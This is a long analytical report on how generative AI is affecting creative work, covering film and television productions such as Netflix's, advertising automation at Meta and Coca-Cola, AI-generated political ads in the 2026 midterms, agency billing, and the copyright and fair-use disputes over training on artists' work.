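The first and last groups aren't comparable, so the 12-point gap between them isn't strong evidence that players dislike AI. Madanamootoo and Alla took the groups from another study's data, and every game in the group without disclosures had at least 80 per cent positive reviews. They recognise that these games are unusually popular and don't attribute the gap to AI. The same flaw affects the comparison of owners, which also favoured the games without disclosures.

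Madanamootoo and Alla conclude that players receive AI-disclosed games about as well as typical independent games. That conclusion is shaky because it depends on a representative sample of games without disclosures. They also found review data for only 86 of the 200 recent AI-disclosed games they looked up, and their source tends to miss very small titles, so some of the least successful games are probably missing.

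Reviews also come mostly from people who chose to play the game. Players who refuse to buy anything made with AI don't leave a review, so a disclosure could halve a game's sales without lowering its score. Games that added a disclosure after release offer a better test. Researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare their weekly sales and reviews with those of similar games that disclosed nothing. The existing study can't do this because its review counts are running totals, which combine those from before and after the disclosure.

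## Reports from film, television and animation

Most figures on AI-generated film and television come from the companies and directors who made it. They tend to publish numbers that make the technology look good, such as how much faster a shot was made, and leave out how many artists worked on it and for how long.

### One sequence in *El Eternauta*

The creative team of *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science fiction series that Netflix released in April 2025, used generative AI to make a sequence of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. They worked with Eyeline Studios, a production group inside Netflix. According to the trade outlet IBC, Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos called the sequence the first AI-generated final footage in any Netflix original. Sarandos said the team finished it 10 times faster than they could have with conventional effects tools, and that the show could not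 have afforded it otherwise.

Film Stories reports that the series had a budget of $15 million and a generally good reception. According to TechRadar, Sarandos said the audience was "thrilled" with the result, but good reviews of a whole series are weak evidence about one sequence.

Netflix is the only source for the claim about speed, which concerns elapsed time rather than labour. For example, if the conventional version would have taken four artists ten weeks and the generated one took eight artists one week, the work would be done 10 times faster. Elapsed time would fall by 90 per cent, but artist hours would fall by 80 per cent.

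It is also unclear whether anyone lost work. Engadget's *Netflix is already using generative AI in its original shows* describes Netflix as using AI instead of hiring a studio of effects artists. Sarandos's account, which Netflix has an obvious reason to prefer, is that the show could not have included the sequence without AI, so no studio lost a contract.

### Seventeen minutes of a documentary

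By July 2026 Netflix was using generative AI much more widely. Its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports its use in roughly 300 titles that year, mostly in post-production. The examples are large crowds, historical battles and establishing shots in *Glory* from India, *Brasil 70* from Brazil and the US documentary series *The American Experiment*. The count doesn't measure how much AI each title contains, so a series with one generated crowd may count the same as one with hundreds of generated shots.

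*The American Experiment* has 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced footage", which Sarandos said took half the time and half the money of other available methods, according to Lang (2026), in *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*. He said that "in many of the cases" productions would have left such shots out because they couldn't afford them. In its shareholder letter, Netflix claimed only that this happened "in some cases".

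Artists' total hours depend on whether generated shots replace conventional ones or are additional. Suppose a generated shot takes a fraction r of the hours of a conventional one, and a share f of the generated shots would have been made conventionally without AI. For every 100 hours that conventional versions of all the shots would have taken, artists lose 100f hours and gain 100r, so their total hours rise only if f is smaller than r.

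If halving the cost of the documentary footage also halved the hours of work, artists gained work as long as productions would have dropped more than half of those shots without the tool. If a tool cuts hours by 90 per cent, that share would have to be more than 90 per cent. Saying that "many" or "some" shots would have been dropped is therefore too vague to establish whether artists gained work.

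Productions that use AI can still be expensive. *Inside Doug Liman's $70 Million AI-Made Movie* (Zemler, 2026) reports that Liman's *Killing Satoshi*, a feature about the creator of bitcoin, cost $70 million. The film stars Gal Gadot, Casey Affleck and Pete Davidson, and producing images more cheaply doesn't reduce actors' fees.

### Features generated from start to finish

*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction anthology, opened in Los Angeles on 4 December 2026. Generative AI created every image, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026), but the voices and music are human. The director, Zack London, built his following with AI-generated shorts online. Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) summarises interviews in which London said about 31 people made the film, working 60 hours a week for a year. He rejected the idea that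 he had "clicked a button and out came a movie".

If all 31 worked those hours for the whole year, the film took about 97,000 hours, or 48 full-time years. That is about 2 per cent of the labour in Katzenberg's example of a conventional animated film, although an anthology by an online filmmaker is not what he meant by "world-class". The crew did not work a shorter week, since US studios already assume 60 hours when they pay their own effects crews a weekly flat rate.

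*Sanxingdui*, a Chinese feature of about 100 minutes, reached cinemas in October. Chen (2026), in *China's first fully AI-generated feature film to hit cinemas on Friday*, reports that the film's makers worked on it for more than two years, generated over 1.2 million preliminary images and went through more than 100 versions of the whole film. They put the cost at more than 10 million yuan ($1.5 million), about a fiftieth of the budget of *Killing Satoshi*. They described the film as an early attempt to bring generated work to cinemas from short online videos and the low-budget serials that Chinese viewers watch on their phones.

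Other projects are far smaller. China Daily's *Five-person crew completes AI feature in 48 days* (2026) covers another Chinese feature. *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026) describes *Catacombs*, a short that Kévin Mendiboure made alone after thinking for ten years that it couldn't be made.

| Film | People | Time | Most hours this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | about 31 | a year of 60-hour weeks | 97,000 |
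| Chinese feature | 5 | 48 days | 2,900, at 12 hours a day |
| *Catacombs* (short) | 1 | 242 hours | 242 |

The two features' crews differ in size by a factor of more than 30, so there is no standard crew for a generated film. The difference probably reflects how much correction each team was willing to do, and perhaps how much writing, editing and sound work each counted.

Audience reaction to generated films is still unclear. Some online viewers of the *Sanxingdui* trailer doubted the value of such films, and the producers did not know whether they would recover their money. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* doesn't open widely until 22 January 2027. Cheng (2026) notes in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following* that critics call most AI content slop and that younger viewers strongly resist the idea of AI-generated films and shows. Edward Saatchi, who produced *Gods Don't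 Give Gifts*, has been telling wary cinema owners that it is "human-made".

Even a hit would be hard to generalise from. London has more than 1.5 million followers on Instagram, which most five-person crews do not.

### How a generated shot becomes usable

In a hypothetical scene, two actors run along a street while a tower falls behind them. The crew films the actors in a real street, and everything else has to match that footage.

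For a shot of a falling tower, an artist collects photographs of the tower and paints or generates a still of the moment it starts to fall. The effects supervisor approves this still before anyone animates it, because a still is easy to change. The video model then receives the still, the text prompt and usually some of the footage, so that the light and camera angle match.

Each attempt starts from new noise. When generating a shot of a collapsing tower, one attempt has the right dust but the wrong number of floors, and in another the tower falls towards the camera. The artist changes the prompt or the reference and tries again.

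Mendiboure made 3,229 generations in 242 hours, an average of one every four and a half minutes, or more often if he spent some of that time on other work. The makers of *Sanxingdui* generated about 200 preliminary images for each second of the finished film.

**Selection.** Someone has to review the output. At five seconds each, 1.2 million images would take one person about 1,700 hours, or ten months of full-time work. For the tower, the artist might send three versions to the supervisor, who takes one to the director. If the director wants the tower to fall half a second later, the artist may have to generate the shot again, whereas in a conventional simulation an animator could move the start of the collapse and keep the rest.

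The model usually produces one flat picture, in which the actors may no longer match the real ones. The compositor therefore cuts the actors out of the original footage and places them over the generated picture. Dust has to pass both in front of the actors and behind them, which takes at least one more layer. The compositor then matches the focus, colour and film grain.

Artists clean up AI-generated footage by painting out flickering windows, signs with nonsense lettering and debris that vanishes in mid-air. They may also have to raise the resolution to the standard the streaming service or cinema requires.

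For legal clearance, the production checks which tool the artist used, what went into it, and whether the result shows a protected building, a logo or a recognisable face. A generated performance needs separate consent. *First major film made with AI imagery opens in cinemas* (2026) mentions one example, in which the makers of *As Deep as the Grave* used AI to recreate a younger Val Kilmer. Clearing an image can take longer than making it if the artist didn't save the prompts and references.

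### Which jobs gain and lose hours

None of these productions has published timesheets, so the changes below are inferred from the steps used to make the falling tower. They are relative to building and simulating it by conventional means.

| Work | Likely change in hours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling, texturing and simulation | Large fall | The model supplies the tower, the debris and the dust |
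| Lighting and rendering | Large fall | The light is already in the generated picture |
| Cutting out the actors | Little change | They still have to stand in front of the tower |
| Compositing and clean-up | Rise | The picture arrives flat and with errors |
| Review and selection | Rise | There are many more versions to judge |
| Rights and record-keeping | Rise | Someone must trace each tool and input |

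Most of those who gain are compositors, supervisors and coordinators, while specialists in 3D lose out. This fits the forecast that direction will take up more of the remaining time. But a simulation artist can't easily become a compositor in the same month, and a company needs only one supervisor for many shots.

Outsourcing firms in India and elsewhere in Asia would lose more work if productions generated whole films than if they generated only parts of shots, such as backgrounds, even if both saved the client the same amount. These firms do rotoscoping, wire removal and camera tracking, which all start from filmed footage. The tower shot still needs that work, at least until software does it unaided, but *Gods Don't Give Gifts* needed none because it contains no filmed footage.

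The effect on people on set also depends on how much of the production is generated. A series that generates a crowd still employs a camera crew but hires fewer extras. A fully generated feature has no camera crew, costume department or set builders. Of the usual performers and physical production workers, London's crew kept only the voice actors and musicians.

### Netflix's rules for generated material

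Netflix published written guidance for its production partners in August 2025. Willison (2025) quotes its five principles, which in outline are:

- The output must not copy identifiable features of material the production doesn't own, or infringe copyright.
- The tools must not store production data or train on it.
- Where possible, people should use the tools in a secure company environment.
- Generated material is temporary and does not appear in the finished programme.
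- Productions must not use AI to replace performers, create new performances or do union-covered work without consent.

Anyone who answers "no" or "unsure" to one of these has to ask Netflix, which may require written approval. Moodboards, reference images and temporary mock-ups are fine if the production tells its Netflix contact in advance, according to Cineuropa. Productions need approval before they give a tool unreleased Netflix material, such as scripts or production images, or personal details of cast and crew, Broadcast reports. ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use* adds that productions should avoid fabricated content that viewers could mistake for real events.

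The fourth principle allows a production to use generated shots in the final cut if Netflix approves. Netflix's figure of 300 titles, mostly in post-production, suggests that it often grants approval. The guidance therefore protects artists' hours only when Netflix refuses. Netflix's July 2026 shareholder letter doesn't mention the guidance, so the guidance probably still applies.

Netflix's guidance also covers "partner vendors", which include post-production subcontractors, according to TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*. If so, an effects company in Mumbai that cleans up unreleased footage would need tools that don't train on it. Large firms can pay for secure versions or run models on their own machines. Small firms may have to keep doing the work by hand or lose the contract.

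The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences also gives animators some protection. Cartoon Contender's *Gods Don't Give Gifts* (2026) describes Fable's plans to enter the film of the same name for the animated feature Oscar, with billboards and advance screenings for members. In November the Academy ruled the film ineligible because its rules define animation as a human craft. Studios can still release such films, but those that want the award have a reason to keep their animators. Saatchi is still presenting the film to cinemas as animation.

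### Bringing the work in-house

Netflix has also bought and built its own tools. In 2025 it brought its effects and virtual production together under the Eyeline name. In March 2026 it acquired InterPositive, the actor Ben Affleck's film technology company, reportedly for up to $600 million (Fortune, 2026). In July Sarandos said it was still "early days" for results from the purchase.

Guillermo del Toro, who made *Frankenstein* for Netflix, said he would "rather die" than use generative AI.

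In May 2026, Netflix was hiring for INKubator, a unit that would make animated shorts and specials. Job listings described it as a "GenAI-native animation studio". After Cartoon Brew reported on it, Netflix called it an "artist-led animation incubator" and said that films from Netflix Animation Studios would continue to use traditional techniques. Lang expects some people to doubt that promise now that the company uses AI so widely, although Netflix named no animated production among its 300 titles.

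An in-house unit changes who gets the work even when it doesn't reduce the amount of work. When Eyeline makes a shot itself, outside companies can't bid for it or subcontract parts of it. Some artists may find jobs at Eyeline, but they will probably be few compared with the vendors' workforce, and they won't be in the same countries.

### Whether savings pay for more productions

Executives often say that cheaper production will lead to more production. According to Fortune, Netflix says AI will give it "more impact for every dollar" it spends, which could mean more series, better-looking series or higher profits.

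Netflix forecasts that its revenue will grow by 13 to 14 per cent in 2026, while content amortisation, the yearly charge for what it has spent on programmes, will grow more slowly, by about 10 per cent. It expects its operating margin to rise from 29.5 to 31.5 per cent. These figures include live sport and don't separate out savings from AI, and Netflix doesn't report how many productions it started or how many hours their crews worked.

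Even if Netflix reinvested every dollar it saved, effects artists would not necessarily benefit. Suppose effects make up 10 per cent of the cost of a series, and AI halves both that cost and the hours of effects work. Each series becomes 5 per cent cheaper, so the same total budget pays for about 5 per cent more series. Most of the savings go to other workers, such as camera crews, writers and actors, who get about 5 per cent more work. Effects artists get about 53 per cent of their old hours (1.05 × 0.5).

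The number could be better if many of the generated shots would never have existed otherwise, as Sarandos maintains, or worse, because studios have other reasons to make less. *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower* (Ortutay and Chapman, 2026) reports that Netflix said in October it would cut nearly 1,000 jobs, about 6 per cent of its workforce, as part of wider "organizational changes". The article does not mention AI as a cause, and most film crews aren't on Netflix's payroll. Paramount has meanwhile bought Warner Bros. Discovery, which leaves producers with one fewer large company to sell to.

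Very cheap films make the executives' claim easier to believe for the number of films, but not for the number of jobs. A company could make more than 40 films on the budget of *Sanxingdui* for the price of one *Killing Satoshi*. But it would have to make about 33 features, each with a crew of five working for 48 days, to provide as many hours of work as *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, which employed only about 31 people.

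## Reports from advertising

Advertising work is easier for generative systems than work on games or feature films. An online advertisement may run for a week, so a small flaw matters less than it would in a character that players look at for 60 hours. Each campaign needs the same advertisement in dozens of sizes, lengths and languages, and the advertiser can see within days which version people clicked on.

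Generative AI is ideally suited to making versions of an existing picture. The main campaign film is harder to automate, because millions of people see it and a bad one can embarrass the brand. Devising the campaign's idea is harder still. Clicks can show which of two finished advertisements did better, but not how an idea that nobody produced would have done.

### How platforms make and test advertisements

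A small business can now advertise on Facebook or Instagram without an agency. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the advertiser gives Meta, which owns both platforms, an objective, a budget, a country and a set of assets. Meta's system then decides who sees which version, where and at what price. Advertisers can use another Meta tool, Ads Creative Studio, to turn one video into several with different audio, lengths, captions and end scenes, according to MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026). Junior designers and production houses used to do much of this work.

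Five pictures, four headlines and three lengths make 60 versions of an advert. A designer who spent 20 minutes on each would need 20 hours. An automated system can produce them all, show each to some users, and move the budget towards those that get the most clicks or sales.

Testing has limits, though. To compare two versions reliably, an advertiser needs roughly this many views of each:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

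where p is the click rate and d is the difference to detect. In Ju and Aral's experiment with human and AI partners, the click rate was 0.14 per cent. At that rate, it takes about 1.1 million views of each version to detect a 10 per cent improvement, but only about 11,000 to detect a doubling. A local bakery could therefore spot a runaway success among its 60 versions but could not rank the rest. A platform can learn more by pooling results from many advertisers, which gives it an advantage over any single agency.

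This is a problem for the forecast that artists will become directors, because choosing between versions is part of directing, and here the platform does it using click data. However, clicks capture only part of what an art director looks for. For example, a picture that makes a cake look twice its real size may get more clicks but later lead to more complaints.

The advertiser has to deal with those complaints. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* that Meta's terms from 30 October 2026 make advertisers solely responsible for its AI edits to their advertisements. Advertisers therefore still have a reason to look at every version. Looking at 60 versions for a minute each takes an hour, and in a small business the owner will probably do it.

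### Meta's plan for full automation

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the newsletter Stratechery in May 2025 that the goal was for a business to state its objective and connect its bank account, without needing to do any creative work, targeting or measurement itself. The Wall Street Journal reported a month later that Meta aimed to let brands create whole advertisements with AI from a product picture and a budget by the end of 2026.

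With less than four weeks of 2026 left, most of the parts exist. In June Meta announced an "end-to-end" suite for which advertisers need to provide only context and guidance, according to *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026). *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the launch's new tools for pictures, testing and text. In October Meta was still testing better conversational guidance for advertisers, according to *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026). Advertisers still normally supply some assets, so Meta is closer to the goal the Journal described than to Zuckerberg's.

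Many advertisers had tried such tools well before this. Meta said in January 2025 that more than 4 million advertisers used at least one of its generative tools, up from 1 million six months earlier. Google said in July 2025 that more than 2 million advertisers used its tools, 50 per cent more than a year earlier. Both figures are old and probably understate current use. They also include advertisers who used a tool only once for a minor task, such as accepting a suggested headline.

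Spending is a better measure of how much advertisers rely on automation. In October 2025 Zuckerberg said advertisers were spending at a rate of $60 billion a year through Meta's fully automated campaigns, which was about 30 per cent of Meta's advertising revenue. But the automation includes targeting and bidding, so an artist may still have made the pictures.

Not every automated advertisement replaces a commission. A bakery that uses one might previously have posted a phone photograph. Freelancers who made simple advertisements for a couple of hundred dollars have the most to lose, because AI agents could already complete that kind of job in the Remote Labor Index.

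### Coca-Cola's Christmas films

Coca-Cola is the best-known example of a big brand using AI for a main campaign film. In 2024 it remade its 1995 Christmas commercial, "Holidays Are Coming", with generative AI, and in 2025 it released what it called a "refreshed and optimized version", according to Food Dive. The 2025 version shows animals watching the company's red trucks drive past.

Five AI specialists worked through more than 70,000 clips in 30 days to make Coca-Cola's AI Christmas ad, according to the company's making-of video, which TheWrap's *How Coca-Cola Made Its AI Christmas Ad With 5 Specialists* summarises. Landymore reports 100 staff in *Coke’s New AI-Generated Ad Required 100 Staff and 70,000 AI-Generated Clips*. The figures can both be right if the 100 includes staff at Coca-Cola and its agencies who planned, reviewed and approved the work, and the five are those who ran the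 models.

The five specialists averaged about 470 clips each per day, or one every minute and a half in a 12-hour day, so they must have generated many clips in batches. If each clip lasted five seconds, watching all of them once would take 97 hours, or about 19 hours per specialist. They therefore spent most of the month on other work, such as prompting, comparing and correcting.

Coca-Cola's marketing chief, Manolo Arroyo, told The Wall Street Journal that the company used to start such a project a year ahead and could now finish it in about a month. Like Netflix's claim about *El Eternauta*, his comparison describes elapsed time, not hours of work.

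Coca-Cola's AI-generated Christmas advertising in 2025 reused a 30-year-old idea, but the company used a conventional shoot for its new story that year. eWeek's *Coca-Cola Gets Into AI-Generated Spirit With Holiday Ads* reports that "A Holiday Memory", a filmed commercial about a mother preparing for the holidays, led the campaign and was made with a dedicated team at the agency group WPP.

### How audiences responded

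Critics hated the generated films, but ordinary viewers seem to have liked them. The testing company System1 showed the 2025 film to a panel, and it scored 5.9 stars, the maximum. System1's *AI or No AI, Coke Gets the Christmas Love* reports that a few viewers criticised the use of AI, while most enjoyed the animals and trucks. The 2024 film also scored 5.9, according to The Grocer.

These scores show that AI didn't ruin the films, but they don't rule out a smaller loss. System1 attributes much of the success to the trucks, the music and Santa, which Coca-Cola has used for decades. A conventional remake with the same elements might have done equally well. It couldn't have scored higher, even if viewers had liked it more, because the AI film already has the top score. System1 also sells these tests to advertisers, and its panel rated the film without having to buy anything.

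Coca-Cola nevertheless moved away from AI-generated Christmas advertisements after the backlash, Kelly (2026) reported on 19 November 2026 in *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign*. Its new commercial, "Enjoy Joy", shows family and friends and has separate versions for general and Hispanic audiences in the US, according to Coca-Cola's *It’s Beginning to Look a Lot Like Coca‑Cola*. The company hasn't given up on the technology, though. Only six weeks earlier, its Fanta brand had an AI-generated Halloween advertisement, which Foley (2026) panned in *Fanta's AI slop Halloween advert is a real horror show*.

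A brand may reasonably care about a hostile minority even when a panel is happy. Complaints bring bad press to a company that spends heavily on its image, and production savings are small compared with the cost of showing a Christmas film worldwide.

Live campaigns offer a better test than panels because people don't know anyone is studying their response. Ju and Aral found no difference in clicks between advertisements made by pairs of people and those made by people working with an AI partner. Researchers at Columbia University and other institutions examined a much larger set of advertisements on the network Taboola. AI-generated advertisements had a click rate of about 0.76 per cent, compared with 0.65 per cent for the rest. The gap largely disappeared when the researchers compared similar advertisements from the same advertiser, which suggests that much of it was probably due to differences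 between the advertisers who used the tools and those who didn't.

Advertisements that looked artificial did worse in the Taboola data, and generated ones that people took for human work did best. The artificial-looking ones may have done worse because of flaws such as waxy skin and odd lighting, rather than because viewers object to AI itself. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show people the same picture with and without an AI label. Either way, advertisers have a commercial reason to pay someone who can remove the artificial look.

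### Generated advertisements in the US midterms

Election campaigns work to fixed deadlines, and their advertisements lose their value on election day. Campaigns adopted AI-generated material very quickly in 2026. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times as high as in the 2024 election.

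The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had followed the growth since the spring. The October count comes from *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

| Count | Advertisements | Spending | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | $610,000 |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | $490,000 |
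| 11 October | 220 | over $137 million | $620,000 |

The group's staff look for disclaimers, news reports and images that look AI-generated. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), they miss many cases. Some of the growth may come from better detection. The multiple since 2024 is so large mostly because the group found less than $50,000 of such spending in that election.

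The $187 million in the Wesleyan figures is an estimate of what campaigns paid to show the advertisements on television and online, not of what artists lost. Most of that money goes to broadcasters and platforms however the picture was made. The full spending on a commercial is counted even if only a single handshake in it was generated. If production normally costs a tenth as much as airtime, conventional versions of all these advertisements would have cost about $19 million to make. Crews and artists probably lost less than that, because the generated versions also needed paid work and some would not otherwise have existed.

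Rogelberg gives the handshake as an example of AI replacing stock footage, so a photographer or filmmaker may have lost a sale. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that political professionals also use AI for scripts and voiceovers. This puts writers and voice actors at risk.

Other scenes had no obvious equivalent before AI. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign showed a generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a speech he never gave. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes many such attack advertisements. Without AI, a campaign might have hired a lookalike or a cartoonist, but would more likely have used an unflattering photograph.

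Voters object more clearly to deception than to cheaply made pictures. In a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95 per cent of likely voters said it was unacceptable to generate a video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84 per cent said the same even of a generated voice that sounded like the campaign's own candidate. Only 27 per cent of the advertisements in the October count disclosed their use of AI, and *AI Is Reshaping Political Ads* (Bonn, 2026) describes such advertisements as increasingly hard to spot. Campaigns may therefore lose little by ignoring these objections.

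The difference between the parties could help researchers measure lost work. Republican advertisers were behind 81 per cent of the 220 advertisements and Democrats behind 12 per cent, and few production companies serve both parties. Researchers would learn much more from comparing what each side's companies paid editors, illustrators and voice actors in 2024 and 2026 than from the airtime totals.

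### Job cuts at the agency groups

The largest recent job cuts at an agency group followed a merger. Omnicom completed its purchase of Interpublic in November 2025, and within days said it would cut more than 4,000 jobs and retire the agency names DDB, FCB and MullenLowe. Most of the cuts were in administration, and the merger alone could explain them.

WPP's workforce fell by 6 per cent, from about 111,000 in mid-2024 to 104,000 in mid-2025. Its underlying revenue fell by 4.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, and its rival Publicis won the Mars media account and Coca-Cola's in North America. WPP had also sold its stake in the public relations firm FGS Global, whose staff kept their jobs but no longer counted as WPP employees. The lost revenue and the sale explain most of the fall in headcount, so AI can account for little of it.

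Publicis, which won the accounts, meanwhile grew by more than 5 per cent. That growth would be surprising if AI had sharply reduced what clients needed from agencies by then, although one company can grow while the whole market shrinks. Media accounts also mainly involve planning and buying advertising space, so losing one affects few illustrators.

Agency headcounts leave out many of the artists whose work is most exposed to generative AI. When an agency generates a picture instead of commissioning a shoot, the photographer, set builder and retoucher lose the work, but they are not on the agency's payroll, so its staff numbers might not change.

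Agencies are also starting to sell tools that can do some of their staff's work. In October 2025, WPP launched a version of its AI software that lets brands plan, make and publish campaigns themselves. In June 2026, Meta announced an integration with WPP alongside its new creative tools, according to MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Creative Solutions, WPP Integration, Creator Platform* (2026). An agency that makes money this way needs engineers and account managers more than people who resize banners.

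### How agencies charge

Agencies have traditionally billed for their staff's time, which gives them little reason to work faster. If an agency charges $150 an hour and pays $90 an hour in staff costs, cutting a job from 100 hours to 52, as in the earlier example, reduces what it earns after staff costs from $6,000 to $3,120.

| Arrangement | Client pays | Staff cost | Left for the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
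| Before AI, by the hour | $15,000 | $9,000 | $6,000 |
| With AI, by the hour | $7,800 | $4,680 | $3,120 |
| With AI, old price kept as a fixed fee | $15,000 | $4,680 | $10,320 |
| With AI, fixed fee 25% lower | $11,250 | $4,680 | $6,570 |

Under hourly billing, the client gets the whole saving and the agency's margin almost halves. A fixed fee per film or picture lets the client and agency share the saving, as in the last row. Agencies that expect large savings therefore have an interest in charging for output or access to software before clients renegotiate. The figures exclude the cost of the tools, which would reduce what the agency keeps.

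Artists receive none of the saving in the table, and their paid hours fall by 48 per cent in every case. Freelancers on a day rate, like agencies that bill by the hour, earn less when the work takes less time. Illustrators who charge a fixed fee are better off at first, because they can finish sooner and keep the full price. That advantage lasts until clients learn how long the work now takes, or find another illustrator who will do it for less.

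Some clients would rather pay for results, such as a share of extra sales. That works reasonably well for an online advertisement with a link to a shop. For a Christmas advertisement like Coca-Cola's, it is hard to tell how much of December's sales came from the advertisement and how much from the price, the weather or the brand's trucks, which have been popular since 1995.

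## The dispute over training on artists' work

Many artists would object to image generators even if nobody had lost a job to them, because developers trained them on artists' pictures without asking. These artists complain that developers copied their work without consent and paid nothing for it, and that the systems imitate living artists' styles and compete with the people whose pictures they were trained on. A remedy for one complaint may not address another. A royalty, for example, pays artists but doesn't let them refuse the use of their work.

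### Copying without consent

Developers have to copy a picture to train a model on it. Artists argue that putting a portfolio online to attract clients doesn't give a company permission to copy it into a commercial product. Businesses that own pictures make the same complaint. Evox Productions, which photographs cars, accuses Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of using at least 100,000 of its photos, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

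The best reply is that people also learn from earlier art. An illustration student may study hundreds of living artists and doesn't need permission from any of them.

Two federal judges in California disagreed in the same week of June 2025 about whether training AI is comparable to teaching people. William Alsup, ruling on a suit by authors against Anthropic, likened their complaint to one about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Vince Chhabria, ruling on a similar suit against Meta, rejected the comparison because a pupil can't produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time.

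Even if the comparison between a model and a student is fair, it doesn't settle how a developer may obtain its copies, since a student who learns from stolen art books has still committed theft. Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic could scan and train on books it had bought, but could not keep a permanent library of pirated ones. Pictures on the open web fall between these cases, since anyone can look at them for free but few artists have agreed to any other use.

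### What payment would come to

Developers often answer the demand for payment by saying that a model learns from so many pictures that even a large sum would give each contributor very little.

The largest settlement so far, Anthropic's, gives a rough idea of how much an author might receive. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion after a federal judge found that it had stored more than 7 million pirated books. The court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers only about 482,000 works, or about $3,100 per book, largely because it leaves out duplicates and books without a timely US copyright registration. If legal costs take a fifth and the author splits the rest equally with a publisher, the author receives about $1,245.

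Image collections are far larger. LAION-5B, a public list of web images from which Stability AI drew training data for Stable Diffusion, has 5.85 billion entries. The same $1.5 billion would come to 26 cents per entry, or about $510 for an illustrator with 2,000 pictures on the list, before legal costs.

Lost sales could easily exceed that payment. Suppose the illustrator sells 100 image licences a month on the stock site that Goldberg and Lam studied, at about $1 each, and loses 28 per cent of those sales to generated pictures. The illustrator would lose $28 a month, so the payment would cover about 18 months of losses.

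However, most of the images on the list are not professional art, but things such as product shots, holiday snaps and logos. If only 1 per cent came from artists with a valid claim, each picture would earn about $26 and the illustrator would get about $51,000. The argument that payment would be trivial therefore depends heavily on which pictures qualify. A settlement limited to registered works, like Anthropic's, would pay more per picture but exclude many illustrators, who seldom register their work.

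Anthropic's payment also isn't a market price for training, because it settled claims about pirated copies after Alsup had already ruled that the training itself was fair use.

### Imitation of a living artist's style

In 2022 a Reddit user fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 pictures by the American illustrator Hollie Mengert, without her involvement, and released the result publicly. Anyone could then generate pictures in a style close to hers. Andy Baio's *Invasive Diffusion* (2022) reports that the training took about two and a half hours and cost less than $2.

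Copyright protects particular pictures but not the style they share. Many artists would probably regret a change to that rule. If anyone could own a style, a company with a large back catalogue would have the strongest claims, and Disney could threaten to sue an independent animator whose characters looked too much like its own.

Artists like Mengert can still be harmed, because clients who search for their names may find imitations. A narrower rule that stops companies from using a living artist's name to sell or steer a generator could address this without giving anyone ownership of a style. It wouldn't stop a user from uploading one of the artist's pictures as a reference.

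### Competition from the finished product

Artists' most economically important complaint is that their work helped build a competitor. Developers reply that copyright has never protected anyone from competition by new works. If a reader learns from a novel and then writes a better one, the first novelist can't stop them, even if the second book takes all the sales.

Alsup accepted that reply. Chhabria did not. He suggested that a flood of competing works could harm the market for the originals even if none of them copied a particular book. He called this market dilution and thought it would often make unlicensed training illegal, but he ruled for Meta because the writers who sued had presented almost no evidence of it. Studies of whether AI output crowds out human work could therefore decide a case under Chhabria's approach, though they hardly matter under Alsup's.

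### The four fair-use factors

Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors, which Klehr Harrison's *In a first of its kind ruling* sets out:

1. **Purpose and character.** Judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it does something new with the work. Developers say that training extracts general patterns from pictures. Artists reply that the result is more pictures, for the same buyers.
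2. **Nature of the work.** Creative works get more protection than factual ones, which helps artists.
3. **Amount used.** Developers copy whole pictures, but a judge may give more weight to how much of each picture the public eventually sees.
4. **Effect on the market.** This covers the value of the original work and its potential market, including markets the owner has not yet entered.

Courts weigh the fair use factors together rather than counting how many favor each side. In the trial ruling on ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that copied legal summaries to train a search tool, the judge decided the first and fourth factors for the summaries' owner, Thomson Reuters, and the other two for ROSS. ROSS still lost, as Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains. The judge called the fourth factor the most important.

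Lawyers argue about three kinds of market harm. A generator may output a near-copy of a particular picture, so that nobody needs to buy the original. The copyright owner may lose fees for licensing pictures as training data. Generated pictures may also take buyers away from human-made ones without copying any particular picture, which is called dilution.

The argument about lost fees can be circular, since an artist loses a fee only if the developer needed a licence. The ROSS trial judge nevertheless counted the potential market for training data, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*. Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to count that market.

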